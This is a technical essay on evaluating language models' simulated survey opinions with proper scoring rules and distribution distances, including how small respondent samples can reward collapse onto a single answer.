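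Forecasters often correct for difficulty with a skill score, which rescales results so that a reference forecast gets 0 and an ideal forecast, usually one that was certain of whatever occurred, gets 1. If the reference is the uniform report and the score is Brier, the matched report in the running example has a skill of only 0.12, though no report could do better. Gneiting and Raftery also note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Subtracting the floor is safer. It leaves the divergence (for log loss) or the squared distance (for Brier), which is zero for a matched report on any question, and it doesn't change the ranking of models tested on the same questions. However, it requires a good estimate of *p*, which a handful of respondents can't provide.

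The floor also depends on what information the model has about the respondent. Brier's real forecaster scored 0.19 on the ten occasions, far below 0.42, because he could partly tell wet periods from dry ones. In the Pew poll, 43% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans chose "a great deal". Suppose a model predicts only whether a person chose that answer, in a sample with equal numbers from each party. Its expected Brier score can't go below 0.412 if it has no information about the person, but can fall to 0.373 if it is given the person's party. Much of the disagreement that looks irreducible in a pooled population may be predictable from facts about the people in it.

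### Building a proper score from an entropy

The entropy in the log loss proof is one case of a general pattern. Every well-behaved proper score has a function *H* that gives the floor for each possible population. This function is concave, so its graph bends downwards like a dome, and if the score is strictly proper, the dome has no straight stretches. McCarthy and Savage established this result for finite lists of answers, along with its converse, that any concave *H* can be used to construct a proper score.

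To do so, draw the straight line, or with more options the flat plane, that touches the dome at the model's report *q*. The penalty for each answer is the height of that tangent above the point where everyone gives that answer. In symbols, with *H*′ standing for the slope of *H* in the direction of each option,

S(*q*, *y*) = *H*(*q*) + *H*′(*y*) − Σ*q* *H*′.

The average penalty over the population is then the height of the tangent at *p*. A tangent to a dome never passes below it, so the average penalty is at least *H*(*p*). It equals *H*(*p*) when the model reports *p*, because the tangent then touches the dome at *p*.

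Take a yes-or-no question and the dome *H* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. If 70% say yes, the dome's height is 0.42, which is the lowest average penalty a model can get. A model that reports 0.90 is scored by the tangent to the dome at 0.90, which gives a penalty of 0.02 for a yes and 1.62 for a no. Its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, which is 0.08 above the minimum. These penalties are the two-option Brier score. If we start instead from Shannon's entropy, −Σ*q* ln *q*, the slope for answer *y* is −ln *q*(*y*) − 1, and the tangent formula simplifies to −ln *q*(*y*), which is log loss.

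The same picture works for accuracy, but the curve has a different shape. The lowest expected error is 1 minus the share of the most common answer, and with two options its graph is shaped like a tent. The tangent at any point on one side of the tent runs along that whole side, so every report with the same top option gets the same expected score, whether or not it matches the spread.

According to *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012), almost any decision problem can also be turned into a proper score by taking the action that would be best if *q* were true and scoring *q* by the resulting loss. For a moderator who removes comments that at least 25% of readers find toxic, this score is proper because reporting the true share always leads to the best decision. It isn't strictly proper, because reports of 0.26 and 0.99 both lead to removal.

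### Calibration and sharpness

A proper score over a set of questions combines several qualities that a researcher may want to see separately. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

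The expected score of any proper rule splits as follows:

expected score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is how far the model's reports diverge from the answers people give when the model makes those reports. Discrimination is how far those answers differ from the overall average, which shows how well the model separates questions that people answer differently. Uncertainty is the lowest expected loss for a model that gives the same report for every question.

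Suppose a test contains equal numbers of harsh comments, which 80% of readers find toxic, and mild comments, which 20% find toxic. A flat model gives every comment a probability of 0.5, a matched model gives 0.8 to the harsh comments and 0.2 to the mild ones, and a collapsed model gives 1 and 0. Under the Brier score they come out like this:

| Model | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
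|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Matched | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Collapsed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The collapsed model is the sharpest, but it separates the comments no better than the matched model, and its extra confidence makes it miscalibrated. The flat model is perfectly calibrated in the forecaster's sense, since half of all the answers are "toxic", but its probability is wrong for every comment. Calibration across a test is therefore weaker than calibrated spread, which has to hold for each question. A model can have a low calibration error without identifying which questions divide people, even when the researcher computes the error from every reader's answer instead of from majority labels.

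In the Weather Bureau's experimental forecasts, Brier found that it rained about half the time when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, so he advised them to adjust their scale. But he added that matching the observed frequencies isn't enough to make forecasts useful, and that the most useful ones generally lie near 0 or 1. He thought some of the early criticism of his score came from forecasters' disillusionment at how seldom they could confidently forecast rain.

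The advice to make sharp forecasts applies only partly to opinion polls. A weather forecaster who learns more can hope to move her probabilities towards 0 or 1, because tomorrow will be either wet or dry. A model that learns more about a public split 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 should settle on those probabilities and stay there unless it learns something about the individual respondent.

### The same winner but different rankings

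All strictly proper rules agree that the matched report is best. They can disagree about everything below it. Against the population (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), compare two imperfect reports:

| Report | Squared distance from *p* | Kullback–Leibler divergence from *p* |
|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) | 0.039 | 0.291 |
| (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) | 0.065 | 0.098 |

The report (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) gets a better Brier score than (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), because it has A exactly right and is off by 0.14 on each of B and C. The second report gets a much better log loss, because the first gives C a probability of only 0.01 when 15% of people answer C, and log loss heavily penalises such a large underestimate.

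Log loss is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors on small minorities, because it measures errors more like ratios, while the Brier score measures them as differences. If a model's probabilities are right except that it has moved 0.05 from A to B, the squared distance is 0.005 and the divergence is 0.006. If it has moved the 0.05 from C to B instead, the squared distance is still 0.005 but the divergence is 0.015, because 0.05 is a third of C's share and only an eleventh of A's.

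Schervish's theorem leads to the same conclusion for questions with two options. The Brier score weights decisions at every threshold equally, whereas log loss weights a threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)). That weight is 4 for a threshold of 50% and about 101 for a threshold of 1%. To do well on log loss, a model therefore needs trustworthy probabilities near 0 and 1, which matter to someone who would act on a one-in-a-hundred chance.

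*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* notes that proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and concludes that the choice of rule has to fit the application. In Du's example, outcomes follow the standard bell curve, and two forecasters get the centre right but the width wrong by the same factor, one too wide and one too narrow. Log loss and the continuous version of the Brier score favour the wide forecast. The continuous ranked probability score, a rule for numerical outcomes, favours the narrow one, and the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, rates them equally. Du warns against concluding from this that any of the rules favours wide or narrow forecasts in general.

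Du argues that researchers should always include log loss because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred. The Brier score also depends on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other answers. Suppose a respondent chooses A, the first of three answers. A report of (0.40, 0.60, 0) has a Brier score of 0.72, and a report of (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) has 0.61. Lower is better, so the report that gave A less probability gets the better score. Du regards such results as bad guidance for a decision-maker.

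This complaint is reasonable for a single forecast of a single event. It has less force when a researcher scores a report against a whole population, because many respondents choose B or C and are scored on those probabilities, and any one person's score is only a small part of the average. A better basis for choosing a rule is then how much the researcher wants errors about small groups to count.

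### When a model gives an answer no probability

Log loss has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score can't exceed 2. If a model gives an option zero probability and one respondent chooses it, that respondent's log loss is infinite, and so is the average, however well the model predicted everybody else.

Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the problem. When text-davinci-003 answered the gun question as a Democrat, its log probability for "not at all" was −14.8. Each Democrat who actually gave that answer would add 14.8 to the total log loss, more than ten times the 1.39 from a uniform report. If one Democrat in a hundred gave it, the average log loss would rise by about 0.15.

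There is a case for this severity, because a model that gives zero probability to a view held by 15% of people has made a serious mistake. But some survey respondents misread the question or tick the wrong box, and a single such answer makes the score infinite if the model gave it zero probability. A zero can also come from sampling error. If a researcher estimates *q* by drawing 20 answers from a model that gives C a probability of 0.05, there is about a 36% chance that C never appears.

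The usual remedy is smoothing, which means mixing a little of the uniform report into *q* before scoring it. This makes the score finite, but a collapsed model's score then depends largely on the amount of smoothing. In the running example, the expected log loss is 2.08 if smoothing turns the collapsed report into (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and 3.11 if it turns it into (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). Each further tenfold reduction in the smallest probability adds about 1.04, so published log losses for collapsed models mean little without the smoothing constant.

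Smoothing also makes the score slightly improper for the original report. If a researcher mixes in 3% of the uniform report, the best *q* is the one that equals *p* after mixing, about (0.557, 0.299, 0.144) rather than (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). The distortion is tiny here, but it always favours reports slightly sharper than the truth, and it matters more for options that very few people choose. Researchers who expect many zeros can report the Brier score alongside log loss to see whether their conclusions depend on the smoothing.

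### Answers that come in order

Log loss and the Brier score treat the options as unrelated labels. On the gun question, though, "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. Suppose a respondent answers "a great deal", and two models each give that answer a probability of 0.5. One model puts the remaining 0.5 on "a fair amount" and the other puts it on "not at all". Both get the same log loss (0.693) and the same Brier score (0.5).

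The ranked probability score does distinguish them. It divides the scale at each point between neighbouring options and takes the model's probability that the answer falls before that point. It then adds up the squared errors of these probabilities. Four options give three cuts, and for a respondent who chose the first option, "a great deal", the correct probability is 1 at each. The first model has 0.5, 1 and 1, so its score is 0.25. The second has 0.5 at all three cuts, so its score is 0.75.

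The Brier proof, applied to each cut between ordered options, shows that the ranked probability score is proper. If *P* is the share of people at or below a cut and *Q* is the model's probability for the same range, the expected penalty at that cut is *P*(1 − *P*) + (*Q* − *P*)². The total is lowest only when *Q* equals *P* at every cut, so the model must match the share for every option to get the best expected score. If the model instead puts all its probability on one option, its penalty is the number of steps between that option and the respondent's answer. The median answer is the best single option, but matching the spread gives a lower expected penalty unless everyone agrees.

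Treating the three options of the running example as ordered, say "support", "unsure" and "oppose", gives these results:

| Report | Probability at or below A | At or below B | Expected ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 1 | 1 | 0.600 |
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.456 |
| Over-concentrated | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.448 |
| Matched | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.375 |

The over-concentrated report now scores slightly better than the uniform one, whereas it scored worse under both log loss and the Brier score. It puts too much probability on "support", but the uniform report puts too much on "oppose", which is two steps away from what most people answered. Whether a partly collapsed model is worse than a uniform guess therefore depends on whether the researcher counts the distance between answers.

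Counting distance has a drawback on polarised questions. Du objects that the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the ranked score to numerical outcomes, is best when the outcome falls near the middle of the forecast, even if the forecast gave that region almost no probability. The same can happen on a survey scale. Suppose a model predicts a polarised public and gives the four options probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. If a respondent gives the second answer, the ranked score is 0.655. If she gives the first, to which the model assigned nine times the probability, the score is 0.755, which is worse. The polarised forecast still has the best expected score when the public really is polarised that way. But when a researcher compares imperfect models on such a question, the ranked score could give only a small penalty for missing the gap in the middle, which log loss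 would penalise heavily.

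## Do distances between distributions still work when only a few people answered?

Log loss and the Brier score compare a model's probabilities with one respondent's answer at a time. Most studies of opinion polls instead measure how far those probabilities are from the share of respondents who gave each answer. With thousands of respondents, a model that matches the population scores best on any of the usual distances. With three or five respondents per question, which is typical of labelled datasets, two of the most popular distances can reward collapse onto a single answer, just as accuracy does.

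### Three distances

Total variation distance, as before, is half the sum of the gaps between *p* and *q*:

TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ|*p* − *q*|.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of how well language models simulate opinion surveys, equivalently defines the distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. In the running example, *p* is (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) and the over-concentrated report is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The distance is ½(0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.25, and the event with the largest difference is "the answer is A".

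Wasserstein distance applies to options that come in order. It is the least probability, weighted by the number of steps moved, that would turn one distribution into the other. There is a simpler way to calculate it, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses on ten-point survey scales. As with the ranked probability score, cut the scale between neighbouring options and compare *P* and *Q*, the shares of people and of model probability at or below each cut:

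W(*p*, *q*) = Σ|*P* − *Q*|, summed over the cuts.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, *r* = ½(*p* + *q*):

JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*r*).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from each distribution to the average of the two. That average gives some probability to every option that either distribution uses, so the result stays finite even when the model gives a popular answer no probability. The maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, or 1 with base-2 logarithms. Some researchers report the divergence and others its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Nie and colleagues used as their main measure. The two give quite different numbers, and the choice also affects which reported distribution scores best.

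| Report | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed (1, 0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.189 |
| Over-concentrated (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.037 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| Matched (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is known exactly, all three distances are zero only when *q* equals *p*. Total variation adds up the absolute gaps between *p* and *q*, so one non-zero gap makes it positive. Wasserstein distance is zero only if the cumulative shares *P* and *Q* match at every cut between options, which means the share of each option matches too. Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only if *p* and *q* both equal their average, and therefore each other.

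### From a distance to an alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for OpinionQA because total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence ignore the order of the options. If everyone answered "a great deal", a model that always said "a fair amount" and one that always said "not at all" would do equally badly on both of those measures, but their Wasserstein distances would be 1 and 3. To calculate the distances, they numbered the options 1, 2, 3 and so on. They left out refusals, and when the last option was a hedge such as "about the same", they gave it the average of the other numbers.

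They then turned the distance into a score on which 1 is a perfect match:

alignment = the average over questions of 1 − W(*p*, *q*)/(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of options. *N* − 1 is the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, so it is also the largest possible distance.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied this formula to 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which has more than 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment among the models tested, at 0.8621. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) also uses Wasserstein distance, partly because accuracy gives every wrong top answer the same score.

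A score like 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial model would get. On the gun question, a model that gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 has an alignment of 0.91 with US adults. One that always answers "a fair amount" gets 0.72, and one that always answers "a great deal" gets 0.59. GPT-5's average comes from different questions, in the World Values Survey, so it can't be compared directly with these figures. But the gun question shows that an uninformative model can score above 0.9 when people are divided.

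The formula also penalises collapse only lightly if the model picks a middle option. On the gun question, always saying "a fair amount" gives a total variation distance of 0.71 but a normalised Wasserstein distance of only 0.28, because few people chose an answer more than one step away. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found the same pattern in real models. The probabilities read directly from the models' next-word predictions were concentrated on one option, usually next to the most common human answer, and they looked less bad when the paper replaced total variation with one minus the alignment score.

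*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) reports several measures side by side for Pew surveys in Asia. One table gives a small Llama model in Taiwan an alignment of 0.95 and a Jensen–Shannon figure of 0.88 for English prompts and 0.81 for Chinese ones, where 1 is the worst possible. If the questions have about four options, the alignment and Jensen–Shannon figures can't describe the same questions. Measured with base-2 logarithms, Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds total variation, so a value of 0.81 means that at least 0.81 of the probability has to move at least one step. On a four-option question, the alignment would then be at most 1 − 0.81/3, or 0.73. Even if 0.81 is the square root of the divergence, the limit is about 0.78. The alignment scores probably cover non-religious questions, on which Shankar and colleagues say these models did well, while the divergences cover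 questions about religion.

### One respondent

All of this assumes that the researcher knows *p*. In practice she has answers from *m* people and uses the shares in that sample in place of *p*.

Suppose *m* is 1 and the respondent answers *y*. The sample then gives *y* a share of 1 and every other option zero. The model falls short on *y* by 1 − *q*(*y*) and overshoots on the other options by the same total, so the total variation distance is

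½[(1 − *q*(*y*)) + (1 − *q*(*y*))] = 1 − *q*(*y*).

Averaged over the population, the total variation distance between the model's report and a single respondent's answer is 1 − Σ*pq*. This is one minus sampled accuracy, the chance that an answer drawn from the model matches a random respondent's. In the running example, the collapsed report does better than the matched report because its distance is smaller, at 0.45 compared with 0.585.

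Wasserstein distance against one respondent is the average number of steps from the model's answers to that respondent's answer *y*, because all the model's probability has to move to *y*. This is also linear in *q*, so it is again optimal to always give one answer, the median, as under absolute error. On the gun question, always saying "a fair amount" gives an expected distance of 0.84, while matching the public exactly gives 1.13.

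### Several respondents

Suppose the question has two options, yes and no. The model gives "yes" a probability of *x*, and *k* of the *m* respondents say yes. Total variation and Wasserstein distance then both equal |*x* − *k*/*m*|.

The model's report can't depend on which people the researcher happens to reach, so the best report is the one with the lowest average distance over all the samples she might draw. If *x*, the reported share of yes answers, goes up by a small amount, the distance grows for every sample whose share is below *x* and shrinks by the same amount for every sample whose share is above it. Raising *x* therefore lowers the average distance as long as more than half of the possible samples are above it, so the best *x* is the median of the sample share.

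The population share is the mean of the sample share, and the two can differ. Let *s* be the share of the population that holds the minority view. The chance that nobody in the sample holds it is (1 − *s*)^*m*. If this is more than one half, the median sample contains no minority answers, and the best report gives the minority nothing. Solving for *s*, this happens whenever

*s* < 1 − 2^(−1/*m*).

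| Respondents per question | Minority share below which the best report gives it zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 20.6% |
| 5 | 12.9% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

With three respondents from a population split 90 to 10, the collapsed model has an expected distance of 0.100, while the model that reports the true 90 to 10 split has 0.146. A researcher who averaged over many such questions would conclude that the collapsed model represented people better.

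Minorities below the threshold disappear from the best report. For larger minorities, the best report rounds the population share to a nearby multiple of 1/*m*, which can overstate or understate the majority. With five respondents, the best report is 0.80 when 70% of people say yes and 0.60 when 65% do.

Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, used yes-or-no outcomes to prove the general result for models trained on samples. Such training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the model in the direction that lowers the loss on the latest sample. They showed that, for any sample size, there are cases where the average nudge differs from the correct one by at least 2/*e*², about 0.27, when the correct nudge has size 1. They also showed that the report that minimises the expected sample loss is in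 general not the true distribution. For any sample size, there is some population that is not unanimous for which this report has zero entropy, which is opinion collapse in the strict sense.

A larger sample helps with any given question, and Bellemare and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the sample gradient converges to the true one as the sample grows. But any sample, however large, is too small for some nearly unanimous populations. The problem is extreme with one respondent, because the average nudge doesn't depend on the model's current report. It always points towards the majority answer, and training continues until the model reports 0 or 1.

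Bellemare and colleagues tested this in a small experiment with three possible outcomes, 0, 1 and 10, and a model that had to give 1 and 10 the same probability. Training on samples gave different results from training on the true Wasserstein loss. When each sample held one outcome, the model put most of its probability on 0 and ended up further from the target, in Wasserstein distance, than a model trained with Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then trained neural networks to predict the year a song was written, between 1922 and 2011, from 90 numbers describing it. Each song has only one year, so each sample held one answer. The network trained on Wasserstein loss did significantly worse than those trained on other losses, even when measured by Wasserstein loss.

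A third experiment is suggestive but not conclusive. Image generators were trained to complete half-hidden photographs of faces. Those trained with a Wasserstein-based method gave nearly the same completion every time, while a version based on a different distance varied the hair, accessories and background. Bellemare and colleagues suggested that their theorem might explain the difference.

Forecasters had met this problem earlier. In *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) studied how to compare simulated temperatures with a limited number of observed ones. They called a distance *k*-proper if no report has a lower expected distance from *k* observations than the true distribution does. Wasserstein distance fails this test even with one observation. If the truth is uniform between 0 and 1, the true distribution has an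 expected distance of 1/3, while a forecast of exactly 1/2 has an expected distance of 1/4. In their simulations, a forecast made of a few evenly spaced points scored better than the true distribution for every sample size up to 25. They concluded that Wasserstein distance encourages forecasts with too little spread.

### Jensen–Shannon: too concentrated, or collapsed

Jensen–Shannon divergence isn't linear in *q*, so it behaves differently. If the respondent says yes and the model gave "yes" a probability of *x*, the divergence works out as

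*D*(*x*) = ½[2 ln 2 + *x* ln *x* − (1 + *x*) ln(1 + *x*)].

The slope of this curve is ½ ln(*x*/(1 + *x*)). On a question where 60% of people say yes, the expected divergence is 0.6*D*(*x*) + 0.4*D*(1 − *x*), and it is lowest when

0.6 ln(*x*/(1 + *x*)) = 0.4 ln((1 − *x*)/(2 − *x*)).

The best report puts about 0.66 on the majority answer, which exaggerates the majority but leaves about a third of the probability on the minority. Exaggerating helps only slightly, since a report of 0.60 scores 0.208 and a report of 0.66 scores 0.207, where lower is better. Putting all the probability on the majority answer scores 0.277.

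Taking the square root of the divergence changes this. The square root has a very steep slope near zero, so it gives a large reward for exactly matching one respondent. On the same 60–40 question, always saying yes now has an expected distance of 0.333, compared with 0.452 for an honest report of 0.60, and the best report puts all the probability on yes. Nie and colleagues used the square root with 100 labels per example, where this effect is much weaker, but using their measure on a dataset with one label per example would reward always giving the most common answer.

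Hellinger distance, which Shankar and colleagues report alongside Jensen–Shannon, has the same kind of fault. In an example from Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, an event has a probability of 0.25, but a forecast of 0.10 has a smaller expected distance than a forecast of 0.25 when the sample size is 1, 2, 5, 6 or 10.

### Distances that keep the right optimum

The squared distance works for any number of respondents. Write *p̂* for the share of the sample that gave an answer. Its average over possible samples is *p*, and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. When (*q* − *p̂*)² is averaged over samples, the cross terms cancel and what remains is the true squared gap plus that variance. Summing over the options gives

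expected squared distance = Σ(*q* − *p*)² + (1 − Σ*p*²)/*m*.

The second part doesn't contain *q*, so the best report is *p* whether one person answered or a thousand. When *m* = 1, the whole expression is the expected Brier score, and the second part is its minimum.

Kullback–Leibler divergence also works, but only when measured from the sample *p̂* to the model *q*. It is then Σ *p̂* ln(*p̂*/*q*), which splits into Σ *p̂* ln *p̂* and −Σ *p̂* ln *q*. Only the second term depends on *q*, and its average over samples is the expected log loss. Measured from the model to the sample, the divergence is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to an answer that nobody in the sample chose. A model can then avoid an infinite penalty only by giving zero probability to every answer missing from the sample. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print the model-to-sample formula, but their argument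 depends on the sample-to-model version.

A distance between distributions still works with few respondents if it equals a proper score averaged over the respondents, minus the score that the sample's own shares would have received. The subtracted part is the same for every model, so the distance has the same best report as the proper score at every sample size. Total variation, Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances can't be built this way.

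For ordered options, the Cramér distance keeps what Santurkar and colleagues wanted from Wasserstein distance. It uses the same cuts but squares the gaps:

Cramér distance = Σ(*P* − *Q*)², summed over the cuts.

Whether a respondent falls at or below a given cut is a yes-or-no result, so the argument for the squared distance applies cut by cut. Adding up the squared gaps gives Cramér distance, which corresponds to the ranked probability score and still penalises "not at all" more than "a fair amount" when people say "a great deal". Bellemare and colleagues proved that sample gradients are not correct on average if the gaps are raised to any other power, including the first power, which Wasserstein distance uses. In their song experiment, the network trained with Cramér distance had the lowest error, measured in years, and the lowest Wasserstein loss, beating even the network trained on Wasserstein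 loss. It did slightly worse on log loss than the network trained with Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The guarantee disappears if the researcher takes the square root for each question before averaging. On a question with two options, the square root of the squared distance is a multiple of |*x* − *k*/*m*|, which is total variation again. If she wants a square root, she can take it after averaging.

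### A perfect model does not score zero

Even when the correct distribution has the lowest expected distance, that distance can be above zero. Suppose 60% of people say yes, the model reports 0.60, and five people answer. The share of yes answers in the sample can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and it is exactly 0.6 about a third of the time. The model's report is correct, but its expected total variation distance from the sample is 0.166. This falls to about 0.04 with 100 respondents and about 0.012 with 1,000.

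Sampling error inflates the measured distance more for good models than for bad ones. A model that always says yes on this question has an expected distance of 0.40, the same as if *p* were known, because the share of yes answers in a sample can't exceed 1. A model that reports 0.50 is off by 0.10, but its expected distance from five respondents is 0.202, only 0.04 worse than that of a model that reports *p* exactly.

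The OpinionQA formula behaves in the same way. These are expected alignment scores on the gun question, assuming simple random samples:

| Report | *p* known exactly | 5 respondents | 1 respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the public | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Uniform | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Always "a fair amount" | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With one respondent per question, the collapsed model ranks first. With five, the ranking is correct, but the perfect model is barely distinguishable from the uniform one.

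Sampling error doesn't undermine the main results from large polls. With 1,000 respondents, a perfect model would score about 0.99 on this question, so sampling error explains very little of the gap between GPT-5's 0.86 and 1. It matters more for small groups within a large poll. A group that made up 2% of OpinionQA's 4,168 respondents on the gun question would have about 83 members, and a perfect model's expected alignment with it would be about 0.96. A group can therefore look slightly less well represented than the whole public just because it has fewer respondents, and this effect is largest for the models that represent the group best.

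Researchers can estimate the noise by comparing the labels that different groups of people give the same examples. For 200 examples from each of their three sources, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels per example from a separate group. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the new and original label shares was between 0.04 and 0.07, while no model came closer than 0.21. Most of the models' distance was therefore real error. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the noise was much larger. For fine-grained labels, the total variation distance was 0.49 between language models voting together and the human labellers, and 0.45 between different sets of human labellers. For broader categories, the figures were 0.32 and 0.19.

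The distance between two groups of respondents is higher than the distance a perfect model would get, because both groups are noisy samples. If the groups are two halves of the same sample, each is also smaller than the full sample, and the total variation distance between them is about twice what a perfect model would get against all the respondents. A model that matches the split-half distance may therefore still have plenty of room to improve.

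### How many respondents are enough?

Whether distances still work depends on the measure and on whether the labels are for training or for scoring. Kohli studied training. He drew 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of the labels for each of his ChaosNLI training examples and trained DeBERTa on the resulting shares. He repeated this with five versions of the model and five random draws of labels for each size. For each size, he then calculated how much of the improvement from majority-label training to 100-label training it achieved. He measured this with Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human shares and with entropy correlation, which is how closely the model's entropy on each example tracks the entropy of the human labels. A high correlation means the model tends to spread its probability more widely on examples where people disagree more.

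| Labels per training example | Share of the improvement in Kullback–Leibler divergence | Share of the improvement in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Kohli's explanation is that the divergence depends mainly on the share of the most common answer, which a few people's answers are enough to estimate, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. The same pattern appeared on DICES-990, a set of conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe. There, three labels gave 90% of the improvement in divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. He expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to hold elsewhere.

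It is less surprising that three labels work so well given that he trained on Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sample to the model. Under this loss, errors in the individual samples average out over thousands of examples. They would not have averaged out in the same way under total variation, because with three labels the optimal prediction ignores any minority below 20.6%.

Kohli's test examples always kept all 100 labels, so his results don't show that ten people are enough to score a model. But he did compare the entropy of small samples of labels with the entropy of the full 100. The correlation was only 0.44 for samples of three labels, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. Small samples also understate disagreement on average. On a 60–40 question, the true entropy is 0.67, but the average entropy of a five-person sample is about 0.56. A researcher who used three labels to sort questions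 into "agreed" and "contested" would put many in the wrong group.

### What to report

An evaluator should state how many people answered each question, both in the whole poll and in the smallest group she scores. With a few dozen respondents or fewer, she should rank models by squared distance, by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the sample to the model or, for ordered options, by Cramér distance. Total variation and Wasserstein distance are easier to interpret and cause few problems with a thousand respondents, so she can add them when the samples are large.

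She can also remove the sampling noise from the squared distance. For each question, she subtracts (1 − Σ*p̂*²)/(*m* − 1), which on average equals that noise. Suppose four of five people say yes and the model reported 0.60. The squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, the correction is 0.32/4 = 0.08, and the corrected distance is zero. Results for single questions can be negative, but the average over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the model's true squared distance from the population. The method needs at least two respondents per question, and survey weights reduce the effective number of respondents. Total variation has no equally simple correction, so she should print the model's score next to the expected score of a perfect model and the score of the uniform report.

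If she estimates *q* by drawing answers from the model, those draws also need a correction. With *n* draws, the expected squared distance increases by (1 − Σ*q*²)/*n*, and this term does depend on *q*. It is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and largest for one that spreads its answers evenly. With a single draw per question, it cancels the Brier score's penalty for concentration, so always giving the most common answer becomes optimal again. With ten draws, the best report on a 60–40 question is about 0.61, so the distortion is small. The same correction, using the model's sampled shares and *n* − 1, removes it.

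Confidence intervals don't replace these corrections. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* computes one by redrawing the human answers 1,000 times, recalculating the Wasserstein distance each time and reporting the middle 95% of the results, while treating the model's 100 answers as fixed. But a distance can't be negative, so an interval of this kind will almost always lie entirely above zero, even for a model that matches the population exactly. To judge whether a model is distinguishable from a perfect one, an evaluator would have to draw repeated samples from the model's distribution, each the same size as the human sample, and see how often they lie at least as far from it as the real answers do.

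## Does the score measure what a model does or what it can describe?

Every score so far has taken the model distribution *q* as given, but researchers can get *q* from a language model in several ways. They can read the probabilities of the answer letters, ask a question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to write down the percentages. These methods can produce very different distributions from the same model on the same question, and therefore very different scores under a proper scoring rule.

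### Reading the probabilities of the answer letters

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, call the method that Santurkar and colleagues used for OpinionQA the de facto standard. The researcher takes the model's probabilities for the option letters, ignores all other tokens (words or pieces of words), and rescales the option probabilities to sum to one.

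This method takes one run of the model and has no sampling noise, but it can mislead when the model gives the answer letters little probability. Suppose a model gives 0.98 to "I", the start of a refusal, 0.015 to "A" and 0.005 to "B". After rescaling, it appears to favour A by 75 to 25, although it would almost never give either answer.

Limited access to a model's probabilities is another problem. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI returns only the 20 most probable tokens. If an option is missing from that list, the researcher has to make up a small probability for it, and the log loss for everyone who chose it depends on this guess. Answers longer than one token need extra runs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that a distribution over 300 airports takes 300 to 900 runs.

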